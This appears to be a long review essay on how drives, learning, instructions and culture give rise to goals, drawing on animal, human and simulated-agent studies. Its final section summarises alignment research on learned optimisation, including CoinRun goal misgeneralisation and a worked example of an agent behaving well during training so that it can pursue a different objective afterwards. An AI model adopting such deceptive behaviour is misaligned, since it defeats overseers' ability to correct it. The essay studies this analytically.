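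Addiction does establish that how strongly someone wants a thing need not match how good it is. Researchers dispute how often this happens in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats it as an exception, found largely where something has interfered with the dopamine system. The clearest cases fit that description, since they involve lasers, addictive drugs or Parkinson's medication. It is uncertain whether incentive-sensitization theory applies even to all addictive drugs. Some researchers deny that opioids such as heroin depend on dopamine, though Robinson and Berridge reject this objection. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* returned to the question in January 2026.

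Studies of gambling could show whether the split also arises without outside interference. Robinson and Berridge now suspect that some people become sensitised through gambling itself, partly because uncertain rewards have sensitising effects in rats. Compulsive gamblers' brains react unusually strongly to gambling cues. But most of this evidence comes from people who already gamble compulsively, so it doesn't show whether gambling made their brains more reactive or whether people with more reactive brains are more likely to become compulsive gamblers. To find out, researchers would need to scan people before they start gambling and follow them for years.

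## Simulated learners with built-in rewards, since 1991

Researchers have to infer an animal's innate drives from its behaviour and brain, but they can read a simulated creature's reward function in its program. They can therefore build an agent that fits the drive-mapping account exactly and see what it learns to do.

An early and influential study, Ackley and Littman's *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992, often dated 1991), let evolution choose the drives of simulated creatures. The creatures lived in a world of plants, predators and trees to hide in, and each inherited two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into a move, and it changed as the creature learned. The evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was, and it stayed the same for life. If a move raised the rating, the creature became more likely to repeat it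 in similar circumstances, and if the move lowered the rating, less likely.

Each creature inherited an evaluation network that determined what it valued, and learning could change only how it pursued those things. Nobody programmed the creatures to value plants, but one whose network happened to rate nearby plants highly would learn to approach them, eat well and leave offspring with a similar network. A creature that inherited a high rating for nearby predators would learn to approach them too, and would probably leave few offspring.

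Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing surviving populations, but they published no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the earlier simulated world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

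| Kind of creature | Average steps before the population died out |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Creatures that both learned and evolved lasted longest, but only about 6 per cent longer than those that only learned. Natural selection had not shaped the evaluation networks of the creatures that only learned, so evolved goals seem to have contributed little here. Trials of 2,000 steps may have been too short for evolution to have much effect. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, creatures that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural-network creatures that both learned and evolved.

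### Rewards for water and for opening boxes

Evolution favours whatever raises fitness, meaning roughly the number of offspring. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that some other built-in rewards raise an agent's fitness more than a reward for fitness itself. They gave an agent a reward function, let it learn for a lifetime and counted the fitness it earned, then did the same for thousands of other reward functions.

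In one experiment, food and water were in two corners of a small grid, and the corners varied from world to world. Each meal added a point of fitness. Drinking added none, but agents couldn't eat while thirsty. Agents rewarded only for eating did very poorly. The best of the 3,240 reward functions also made thirst slightly unpleasant. At each step, a hungry agent received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. The size of this difference mattered a lot. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents were rarely thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

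In the other experiment, food was in closed boxes, and an agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best reward function still gave hungry agents a slightly less negative reward for a half-open box than for other states. With this reward, agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When the food appeared, they started collecting it at once, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how to get food from the boxes.

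The agent's motive for opening boxes was there from the start, though somebody who watched only the first half of its life might conclude that it had acquired a new goal, since it kept opening them for no benefit. The experiment makes it easier to see how drives like those Butler and White described could help an animal long before it has any use for what it learns. It isn't direct evidence that such drives evolved this way, because Singh and colleagues used an exhaustive computer search and decided in advance that reward could depend on the state of the boxes.

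The two kinds of adaptation also played different roles. Water was useful in every world, so a value for water ended up in the reward function, while each agent had to learn where the water was. This suggests why a learner with a limited lifetime might need a fairly long list of drives. Leaving one out can cause problems. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that simulated agents rewarded only for gaining energy lost interest in mating until mating had its own reward.

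### Hunger as a distance

In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, turned Hull's idea that reward is the reduction of a need into a formula that a learning algorithm can use. The body has several quantities to regulate, such as energy and water. Each has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, the level the body tries to maintain. The drive D is a kind of distance between the two:

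D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for the whole state of the body, the sum runs over all the quantities, and n and m are constants. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the drop in drive that it causes:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that energy is the only quantity, with a set point of 10, and that n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the energy level's distance from 10. A meal adds 4 units of energy.

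| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal is worth 48 to a very hungry agent and nothing to a slightly hungry one, and a full agent is better off without it. This pattern requires n to be larger than m. (Keramati and Gutkin print the condition as m > n > 2, but in the one-quantity case that would make a meal worth *less* to a hungrier agent, so the letters are probably the wrong way round.)

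Under the formula, thirst makes food less rewarding. If the agent with 2 units of energy is also 8 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 25 to it. Keramati and Gutkin cite many experiments in which thirst suppresses animals' responses for food. The formula also makes the agent avoid risk. Two meals in a row are worth 48 + 16 = 64, so an even chance of two meals or none is worth 32 on average, and the agent prefers one certain meal, which is worth 48.

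The agent can also act before a need arises, which older theories of this kind had trouble explaining. Animals, for example, start to shiver at a signal that they are about to be put somewhere cold. If the cold will lower the body's temperature by 2 degrees, the best plan in the model is to warm up by 1 degree beforehand, so that the body is never more than 1 degree from its set point. This plan is best only if the agent values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones.

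Saccharin is a problem for this theory, as it was for Hull's, because it is rewarding but corrects no shortage. Food injected into a vein is also a problem, since it corrects a shortage without acting as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates from taste and smell, before digestion, how much nutrition is coming, and that the formula applies to this estimate. Saccharin is then rewarding because it tastes like sugar. They allow that the link between taste and nutrition could be learned or innate, though Colavita's results suggest that for sweetness it is largely innate. They also warn against extending the formula to money, social rewards or novelty, which don't seem to correspond to any quantity the body regulates.

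Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, added a separate reward for pleasure. Their simulated robots had to keep a battery near a desired level by visiting charging stations, and in some runs each station also had a fixed pleasure value. Pleasure changed what the robots learned, mainly in those that used energy slowly, but it did not affect their behavior when survival was at risk.

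### How a reward reaches a bell

The meal is only the last event in a sequence, and an agent has to learn which earlier situations lead to it. In temporal-difference learning, each situation takes part of its value from the one that follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received in between, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with the term γV(s′) added. Singh and colleagues' agents used a version that stores a value for every action in every situation.

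Suppose a bell rings, then a light comes on, then the meal arrives. The agent always starts with 2 units of energy, so the meal is worth 48. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

| After trial | Value of the bell | Value of the light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 36 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 42 |
| Many | 43.2 | 48 |

On the first trial, only the light gains value, because it alone comes just before the food. On the second trial, the bell leads to a light already worth 24, so the bell's value rises from 0 to 10.8, halfway to 0.9 × 24 = 21.6. The bell ends up worth almost as much as the meal, even though food never directly follows it. With enough steps between a cue and the food, the agent could come to value things that have no obvious connection with food.

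If the agent then eats until its energy is at 10, the meal is worth −16, but the bell's stored value is still 43.2. Keramati and Gutkin attribute the same failure to update in animals to the habit system. They suggest that goal-directed action depends on incentive learning, while responses to signals can use the drive formula directly. This distinction matches the difference between Lopez's thirsty rats and the rats that suddenly wanted salt, though it describes that difference more than it explains it.

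They also propose that even a habit system could make a crude correction by multiplying every stored value by the new drive divided by the old one. If the agent's energy rises from 2 to 6, its drive falls from 64 to 16, and the bell's stored value drops to a quarter of what it was. Because the correction applies to every value, hunger would make an agent work harder for water as well. Something like this may have happened to Dickinson's salt-deprived rats, which pressed a lever more whether or not it had been the source of the salt. But multiplying by a positive number can't turn a negative value positive, so the correction can't explain the rats that approached a lever they had always avoided.

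### Who sets the set points?

The model works well for energy and temperature, whose set points clearly come from evolution. Juechems and Summerfield asked what could play the same role for the other things people pursue. An agent learning to play a video game receives the game's points as rewards, but nature awards no points. An animal that eats an apple gets only the taste, which is a sensation like any other, and has to work out for itself that it is good. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

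Their answer extends the homeostatic model. As people learn, they form new set points on dimensions such as financial security, moral worth or professional status, and getting closer to a set point is rewarding. A school student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge each choice, such as whether to revise or go out with friends, by whether it brings her closer to that goal, without having to compare every possible future.

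Some of Juechems and Summerfield's evidence comes from a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Players' choices depended on how many animals were on offer and which kind they were short of, and activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance. But the game paid people to keep the numbers balanced, so it's hard to say whether they had acquired a set point or were just earning money sensibly. Juechems and Summerfield also cite New York taxi drivers who seemed to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. Later economists have disputed that finding.

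If progress towards becoming a lawyer is rewarding in itself, learning has changed the student's reward function, and the new-content account is right about her. Whether it is depends on where the set point came from and what keeps it in place. Juechems and Summerfield mention that simple needs may give rise to simple goals, and those to more complex ones, in a chain of means and ends, which would be drive mapping. They also mention the influence of friends and advertising, which is closer to how people take on goals from instructions. They say they don't know how people arrive at their goals and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary, so their model is compatible with either account.

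### Curious agents and agents that choose their own goals

Many artificial agents now get a reward for exploring, though Juechems and Summerfield note that it usually supplements an ordinary reward. A common method, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues popularized in 2017, rewards an agent for reaching situations that it predicted badly. The following year Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and simulated environments with this reward alone. The agents made progress in many of the games without being rewarded for the score. One reason is that losing sends a player back to the beginning, which the agent has already learned to predict.

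Burda's group also found a weakness in the agent. When they put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random, it explored the rest of the maze much more slowly. It could never predict the next picture, so the television stayed rewarding. Butler had asked whether his monkeys wanted information or only stimulation. That question has a definite answer for this agent, which was rewarded for surprise. The researchers had hoped that surprise would lead to learning.

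Other agents choose what to practise. In 2019 Cédric Colas and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm several kinds of task, such as reaching a position or stacking cubes, and let it favour those on which its success rate was changing fastest. It rarely practised with cubes that were out of reach, and it returned to old tasks when it started to forget them. In 2020 Colas's group built an agent that learned from a simulated partner, which described what the agent did. The agent then recombined words from these descriptions to set itself goals the partner had never described.

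Each of those goals was new to the agent, but the designers had built in the reward for achieving goals and, in the robot arm's case, a preference for tasks with room for improvement. The arm stops favoring a task once it no longer improves at it, as the drive-mapping account predicts for a goal that serves a drive for competence. These agents are better evidence of the range of goals a few broad drives can produce than of new sources of reward.

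*Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling* (Yang, 2024) also lets the agent learn how much each need counts. The reward for an action is how well it served each need, times that need's weight, summed over all needs. Yang reports that such agents did better than several standard algorithms in scenarios from a shooting game. But the agent chooses the weights that bring it the most reward. If an action serves one need by 5 and another by 1, the agent gains by giving the first more weight, however urgent the second is. Despite the paper's title, these weights are less innate than hunger, because a hungry animal can't make itself better off by deciding that hunger doesn't matter.

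### The coin at the end of the level

Ackley and Littman's creatures kept their evaluation networks until they died. Developers of artificial agents commonly use reward only in training, to adjust the agent's network, and then release the agent without any reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that such an agent's behaviour can depart far from its reward function. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, and the agent got a reward only for reaching it. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level, often straight past the coin.

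This is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Going for the coin and going for the end of the level had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favour learning either goal over the other. The problem shrank considerably when the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels.

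Running to the right could be a habit that doesn't require the agent to represent an outcome. Two other experiments from the same group are harder to explain as habit. In one, agents learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the agents often still went to the corner. The mazes differed, so no fixed series of moves would have taken them there. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined one such network and found parts that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly steer the agent by altering those parts. This suggests that the agent had several goals and that the situation determined which one it followed.

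In the other experiment, agents got a reward for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys long after they had enough for every chest. A rat that kept collecting tokens it couldn't exchange would be behaving similarly.

CoinRun is hard to explain as drive-mapping because the agent started without any drives. Its network began with random connection strengths, so there was no hunger or curiosity for training to link to the end of the level. The trained agent also did not use the reward function to choose its moves. It chose them from a picture of the game, and would have made the same moves if the researchers had made the coin worthless after training. Someone predicting its behaviour from the reward function alone would have expected it to go for the coin rather than the end of the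 level.

A defender of drive mapping could say that the designers' reward is the agent's drive, and that the end of the level acquired a stored value because it predicted the coin. This is partly right, because if the researchers had resumed training with the coin in random places, the agent would very probably have learned to go for the coin. CoinRun therefore doesn't demonstrate a fully independent goal.

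But a rat takes its hunger into every new situation, whereas the reward for the coin was part of the training program and never part of the agent. Even in robots with a simulated hunger, the reward is not part of the agent. After training, Berto and colleagues' robots react to a low battery because their learned policy takes the battery level into account, without computing a reward. An agent that kept an evaluation network and went on learning, as Ackley and Littman's creatures did, could learn that the end of the level was no longer worth reaching, if its network rated the coin rather than the end of the level. Alignment researchers disagree about whether ordinary training can produce something like that network inside an agent.

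## Goals that people take from instructions and from other people, since 1973

Colas's agents were built with a reward for reaching whatever goal they set themselves. People can also take up an arbitrary goal almost immediately. Someone who has just read the rules of a board game may try hard to collect blue tiles, even though such tiles have never brought them food, comfort or praise. This is hard to explain with any version of drive mapping that relies on gradual learning, because the tiles have had no time to gain value by preceding some other reward.

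McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, scanned volunteers' brains while they learned by trial and error which choices paid off more often. A good choice sometimes earned points and sometimes led to a picture of a fractal that the experimenters had just identified as the goal. The volunteers had not seen the picture before, and the goal changed from trial to trial, so no picture could gain value through repetition. They still learned from the pictures, and the dopamine system responded to a goal picture much as it did to points.

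This kind of learning seems to depend on executive function, the abilities people use to keep a plan in mind and act on it. The more strongly the front of the brain responded when the goal appeared, the more reliable the reward signal was when the volunteer reached it. An early version of the paper, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reported that scores on a separate test of executive function predicted how well people learned from goals in particular.

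The brain responses don't show that the pictures had become rewarding in themselves, because a volunteer who has agreed to do a task is presumably pleased by any sign of getting it right. Other research suggests that some apparent signs of reward are signs of progress on a task. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which people picking the best item from a set decided faster when the items were valuable, but people picking the worst item decided more slowly when they were.

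The pictures also lost their importance as soon as the next instruction arrived. A recalculated means behaves the same way in the example of the rat and its tokens. The volunteers' willingness to do the task lasted from one trial to the next, but the experiment wasn't designed to find out where that willingness came from.

### Why pictures teach less well than points

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins tried to find out why people learned less well from goal fractals than from points. Students had to learn which of three keys was correct for each of six images. In some blocks, a correct press produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, a correct press produced a goal fractal and a wrong one a non-goal fractal.

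| Experiment | Correct with points | Correct with goal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| New goal picture on every trial (90 students) | 79% | 65% |
| Same goal picture throughout (93 students) | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent, so the students learned well from both pictures and points. Keeping the same picture removed most of the gap between the two, which suggests that much of it came from having to memorise a new goal each time. Students had to press an extra key to "collect" each good outcome and made few mistakes, so they rarely forgot which picture was the goal. Those who made more mistakes with pictures than with points did not show a larger gap in learning.

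Molinaro and Collins attribute some of the remaining gap to goal pictures feeling less rewarding than points. Students rated getting the goal picture slightly lower than getting points (3.41 against 3.60 out of 5 in the second experiment). In the best model of their choices in that experiment, a goal picture was worth 0.94 of a point on average, although the range of uncertainty included 1. The students with the lowest estimates also had the largest gaps in learning, but this is weak support because the estimates and the gaps came from the same choices.

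Students in the second experiment came to like the goal picture, which is the most interesting result for the dispute. They had no preference between the two fractals before the task, but afterwards they rated the goal picture 0.65 points higher on the five-point scale. It had probably become a conditioned reinforcer, with success as the reward that gave it value. The ratings don't show whether anyone would have worked to see it the next day.

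*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes how instructed goals could come to need less attention. At first, the person holds the goal in working memory and compares each outcome with it, and a match generates a reward. If successive goals have enough in common, the person can form a simpler rule and store it in long-term memory. A player whose goal is always the bluer of two pictures, for example, could just remember that blue is good. This rule would be a learned reward function in a fairly literal sense, but the proposal doesn't explain why the person wants to play.

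People who are given a goal may not learn to reach it through reward. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins sometimes told people to aim for "+0" and avoid "+1". People responded correctly 77 per cent of the time with this goal, compared with 83 per cent when the goal was "+1". The model that best explained their choices combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthens the tendency to press whichever key a person has pressed, regardless of the result. Somebody learning from reward should become less likely to repeat a mistake, but when people had six images to learn, they tended to repeat the same mistakes. They also did this when aiming for "+1", which casts doubt on how much reward learning such tasks involve with either goal.

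### Games that people made up

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied goals that people invented. Volunteers explored a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and each proposed a one-player game with scoring rules. The researchers collected 98 games and translated them by hand into short programs that take a record of what a player did and return a score. For a game of throwing balls from the rug into a bin, the program would check where the player stood and where each ball landed, then count the successful throws.

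The games reused many of the same parts. Five structures, such as holding an object or having it land in something, accounted for almost half of all the structures in the programs, but half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. People also used common sense about physics. Their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, but never stacking balls.

The researchers then built a model to generate new games. It gives each program g a score for how human-like it is:

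f(g) = θ · φ(g)

φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the program, such as its size and whether any part is redundant, and θ is a list of weights. The model learned the weights by comparing the 98 real games with versions that the researchers had damaged by randomly replacing parts of the program. It then altered programs at random, over and over, and kept the highest-scoring one of each type.

A hundred other people rated a selection of the games without knowing which ones people had invented. When the model's games were of the same type as a game that a person had invented, their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people's games on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Raters found the model's other games harder to understand and less human-like. Some of these combined sensible parts that had little to do with each other, such as throwing a golf ball and placing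 a block.

This is good evidence that a new goal doesn't always require a new drive, since people can make many goals from a small stock of parts. It is much weaker evidence about motivation. The model can write a scoring rule without having any motivation to score highly. The volunteers only had to propose a game, and may not have wanted to play it for long. Davidson and colleagues mention a more committed player, Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of his supermarket's car park and took six years to do it.

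### How an outside goal becomes one's own

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is the best-known account of how people come to hold such goals for years. It treats internalisation, the process by which a goal set from outside becomes part of someone's own motivation, as a matter of degree, and names its stages. For example, a boy whose parents make him practise the piano may adopt that goal as his own to a greater or lesser extent.

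| Stage | Why he practises | If his parents stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| External | To avoid a scolding | He should soon stop |
| Introjected | He would feel guilty or ashamed if he didn't | He may continue, but with some reluctance |
| Identified | He has come to think that playing well matters | He should continue |
| Integrated | Playing well fits with his other values and who he takes himself to be | He should continue |

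Deci and Ryan treat enjoying the music for itself separately, as intrinsic motivation, so a boy at the integrated stage may still find scales boring.

According to the theory, people internalise a goal more fully when pursuing it meets three innate needs: competence, relatedness (a sense of connection with others) and autonomy (a sense that one's actions are one's own). The need for competence owes much to White's idea of effectance. Support for competence and relatedness can be enough for a child to reach the introjected stage, but going further also requires support for autonomy. This is close to drive mapping, because old needs determine which new goals people internalise. But under the theory, people also come to value the goal itself, and it is less clear what would happen to an integrated goal that stopped meeting the needs.

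In 1994 Deci and colleagues tested part of this theory with a very dull task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a screen. They varied whether the experimenter gave a reason for the task, admitted that it was boring, and spoke in terms of choice rather than duty. Students given at least two of these did more of the task later, when they were alone and free to do something else, and those who did the most tended to report enjoying it and feeling free. Among students given one or none, those who continued tended to report less enjoyment and freedom, as the theory predicts for introjection.

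The free period lasted only minutes, but Luc Pelletier and colleagues provided longer-term evidence in 2001 by following several hundred competitive swimmers in Canada. Swimmers who trained out of guilt were more likely than others to still be swimming after 10 months, but not after 22. Those who valued the sport for their own reasons were more likely to continue throughout. This fits the stages well, but the researchers did not assign swimmers their motives, and those who valued the sport may also have had kinder coaches or more talent.

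### The prize for drawing

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) found that rewarding children for an activity can make them value it less. If learning to value an activity were just a matter of linking it to something good, the reward should have helped. The experiment involved nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised one group a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave a second group the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave a third group nothing.

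A week or two later, the pens were out again during free play, with no prizes. The children who had been promised a certificate for drawing spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 18 per cent for those given a surprise certificate and 17 per cent for those given none. The drawings that the promised group had made during the rewarded session were also worse than the other groups'.

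The children in the surprise group had drawn for as long and received the same certificate, so neither boredom with drawing nor the certificate itself explains the drop. The difference was that the other children had expected the certificate. Lepper and colleagues argued that these children came to see drawing as something they did for a prize, an effect that psychologists call overjustification. Deci and Ryan argue that the promise made the children feel controlled, which reduced their sense of autonomy.

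Psychologists argued for years about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded from a meta-analysis in 1994 that rewards do little harm overall. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that promised prizes and payments reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task by about 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, depending on what people had to do to earn the reward. Praise tended to increase that time, though not reliably in children.

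Some of the disagreement came from combining results from different kinds of task. In 2001 Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce agreed that promised prizes can reduce interest in tasks people already enjoy, at least when the prize doesn't depend on doing well. They also found that rewards for dull tasks increased the time people later chose to spend on them. Both sides accept that something like Lepper's result occurs, but they disagree about how much teachers and employers should worry.

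The children's drop in interest is hard to explain if motives simply add up, because the certificate would then have given them an extra reason to draw, and removing it would have left their original interest unchanged. Woodworth's singers needed rivalry only to get started, but an outside motive can also weaken children's interest in activities they already like. The result for dull tasks fits Woodworth's view better. However, these experiments mostly measure interest soon after the reward ends, which is too early to tell whether the task has become a new source of reward or only has a stored value that hasn't yet faded.

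### When a belief changes a feeling

Carruthers, in *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, proposes that people have an innate way of acquiring values that is much faster than conditioning. Believing that something is good or bad directly changes how they feel about it, even before they have experienced it. He argues that this ability evolved because our ancestors lived in tribes whose members largely agreed about food, dress, ritual and right conduct. Someone who didn't share the tribe's values risked ridicule or exclusion, and faking them would have taken constant vigilance.

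He cites three effects. People enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive, and the brain's reward circuitry responds more strongly. Children who heard that "Squarefaces" were good and "Thinfaces" bad showed matching attitudes on an indirect test, but pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not produce these attitudes. Five-year-olds assigned to a team at random immediately prefer their teammates.

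Some of these changes last. Carruthers reports that after people choose between two things they had rated equally, they like the chosen one more, and that researchers could still detect the difference three years later. The effect also appears when an experimenter tricks people into believing they made a choice. Carruthers suggests that people infer from their own behaviour that the chosen thing must be better, and that this belief then changes their feelings, though he says this explanation is untested. The same process might explain why the children in Lepper's study lost interest in drawing, if they inferred from drawing for a prize that it wasn't much fun.

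Carruthers thinks that children internalise social rules by coming to feel that forbidden acts are bad, and he thinks other people's approval or disapproval later strengthens the feeling. If he is right, this is an important case of new content. The danger of exclusion explains why the mechanism evolved, but a child can follow a rule without trying to avoid exclusion, just as people can want sex without wanting children, so a defender of drive mapping can't count the evolutionary benefit as the child's motive.

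The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that price affects how much people enjoy wine. Carruthers argues that children pick up rules too quickly and reliably for conditioning to be the explanation. But a child who wants approval can also change behaviour at once on learning that adults disapprove of something, like a rat that recalculates what a token is worth. Many of his other examples concern how much people like something, and enjoying an expensive wine more is a change in an existing pleasure.

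### Alexander's choice

In *The psychology of ultimate values*, Rigoli (2021) describes how drives could lead a person to a lifelong goal. He assumes that people have innate "basic values", including food, sex, social esteem and bonding. In his account, people consider several possible purposes in life and choose the one most likely to satisfy their basic values across the situations they expect to face.

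In his example, Alexander the Great chooses between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The numbers below are the chances of a rewarding experience in each place, and the averages assume that Alexander expects to spend equal time in all three.

| Purpose | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
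| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

Alexander picks conquest as a goal largely because it brings him admiration, but from then on he pursues it for its own sake. In the palace he rallies the nobles for war, although he would enjoy drinking more.

This explains how a goal could come from drives and still sometimes work against them. Whether the goal is independent of the drives depends on whether Alexander ever repeats the calculation. Suppose his soldiers and subjects stop admiring him, and conquest is worth only 0.1 on the battlefield and in the square. Its average value then drops to 0.2, and he should give up conquest if he reconsiders. If he goes on conquering for decades without reconsidering, Allport's description fits him better.

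Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, suggests that when the structure of a society changes, conditioned reinforcement moves people towards new values, while imitating others holds them to the old ones. Values that people imitate could therefore outlast the conditions that made them rewarding, at least for a while.

### Taking away the approval

A defender of drive mapping can say that in all these cases the instruction or the culture supplies only the target, while the motivation comes from wanting approval, feeling competent or being curious. Byrnes, for example, attributes much of how people adopt one another's values to innate social drives. This reply makes predictions, and it is plausible because there is independent evidence for each of these drives.

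If people pursue a goal for approval, they should lose interest in it when nobody can approve. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a rough test of this in 1994 with the dictator game, in which one person receives ten dollars and can share it with a stranger. They made sure nobody, including the experimenters, could know who gave what. About two-thirds of people gave nothing, compared with around a fifth in an earlier experiment with less privacy. Gary Bolton and colleagues found no such effect of anonymity in 1998, so it is uncertain how much anonymity reduces giving. The people who still gave in private may have been following a rule about fairness for its own sake, but they may also have felt sympathy, a motive they already had.

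An experimenter could test the role of approval in the fractal experiments by removing it temporarily. Volunteers could stop whenever they liked, with no one recording their answers, and the experimenter could see whether they still tried to get the goal picture. To test competence, another group could first succeed at many other tasks, or learn that the game was so easy that doing well meant nothing. If neither change made a difference, approval and competence would seem much less likely explanations, though the experimenter would still have to account for curiosity.

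A more demanding test is whether people will learn something new to reach the goal once the instruction no longer applies. Miller's frightened rats passed a similar test when they learned to turn the wheel. The experimenter could tell volunteers that the task was over and the pictures no longer meant anything, then leave them alone with two new buttons, one of which displayed the former goal picture. A comparison group would have seen that picture just as often without ever having it as a goal. If only the first group learned to press for the picture, it would have kept some value of its own. That value could still be left over from when the picture signalled success. To rule this out, the volunteers would have to keep pressing long after the picture had stopped signalling success.

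The reply is weakest if it relies on a general drive to achieve whatever one has set out to do. People may well have such a drive, much as Colas's agents did by design, and drive mapping would then be technically right, because the drive could attach to any instructed goal. But since any goal can satisfy it, the drive barely helps predict which goals a person will pursue. Predicting that would require knowing what other people had asked of them and which requests they had accepted.

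## Alignment researchers on how lifetime learning makes values, since 2019

Developers of artificial agents also have trouble predicting goals. Several goals can fit the behaviour that training rewarded, as the CoinRun experiments showed, and developers can't easily tell which one an agent has acquired.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave alignment researchers much of their vocabulary. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, for network settings that score well on a training objective such as a reward function. The resulting network may itself be an optimiser, with a learned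 objective that nobody wrote. The difference between the two objectives may affect the network's behaviour only after training. For example, a cleaning robot whose learned objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well until it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

Hubinger and colleagues then describe three possible outcomes if a network were trained for so long, and on such varied tasks, that it always did what the training objective required.

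- Internalisation. Training changes the learned objective until it matches the training objective, in new conditions as well as familiar ones.
- Pointing. The system learns what the training objective is, as a fact about the world, and its own objective becomes "whatever that is". (Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment.)
- Deception. The system learns the same fact but keeps a different objective. It behaves well because it expects training to change it otherwise.

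"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) illustrates deception with an agent that wants to reach corner B of a small grid but is being trained to reach corner A. The agent will play five rounds, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B in the first round, training makes A its objective from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, training doesn't change its objective, and it can go to B in the other three. This strategy makes sense only for an agent that cares about what happens after its next training update, knows that training is selecting it for something, and expects that selection to end.

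Suppose a robot discovers that it misunderstood the cleaning standard its training rewarded. If it internalised its own version of the standard, it has no reason to change. If its objective is to meet whatever the standard is, it adopts the corrected version. A deceptive robot also follows the corrected version, but only while training can still modify the robot. It pursues the training objective as a means to something else, much as a rat that recalculates a token's value pursues the token only while it can be exchanged for something else.

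Hubinger and colleagues say a system has internalised an objective if it uses that objective to choose between plans, and has only modelled it if the information about it is just part of the system's beliefs. The system needs no sense of self and no reasons for accepting the goal. Deci and Ryan use "internalisation" differently in self-determination theory, where it is a matter of degree, and a boy who practises the piano out of guilt has partly internalised his parents' goal. By Hubinger and colleagues' standard, he has hardly internalised it, because he knows what his parents want but practises to avoid feeling bad.

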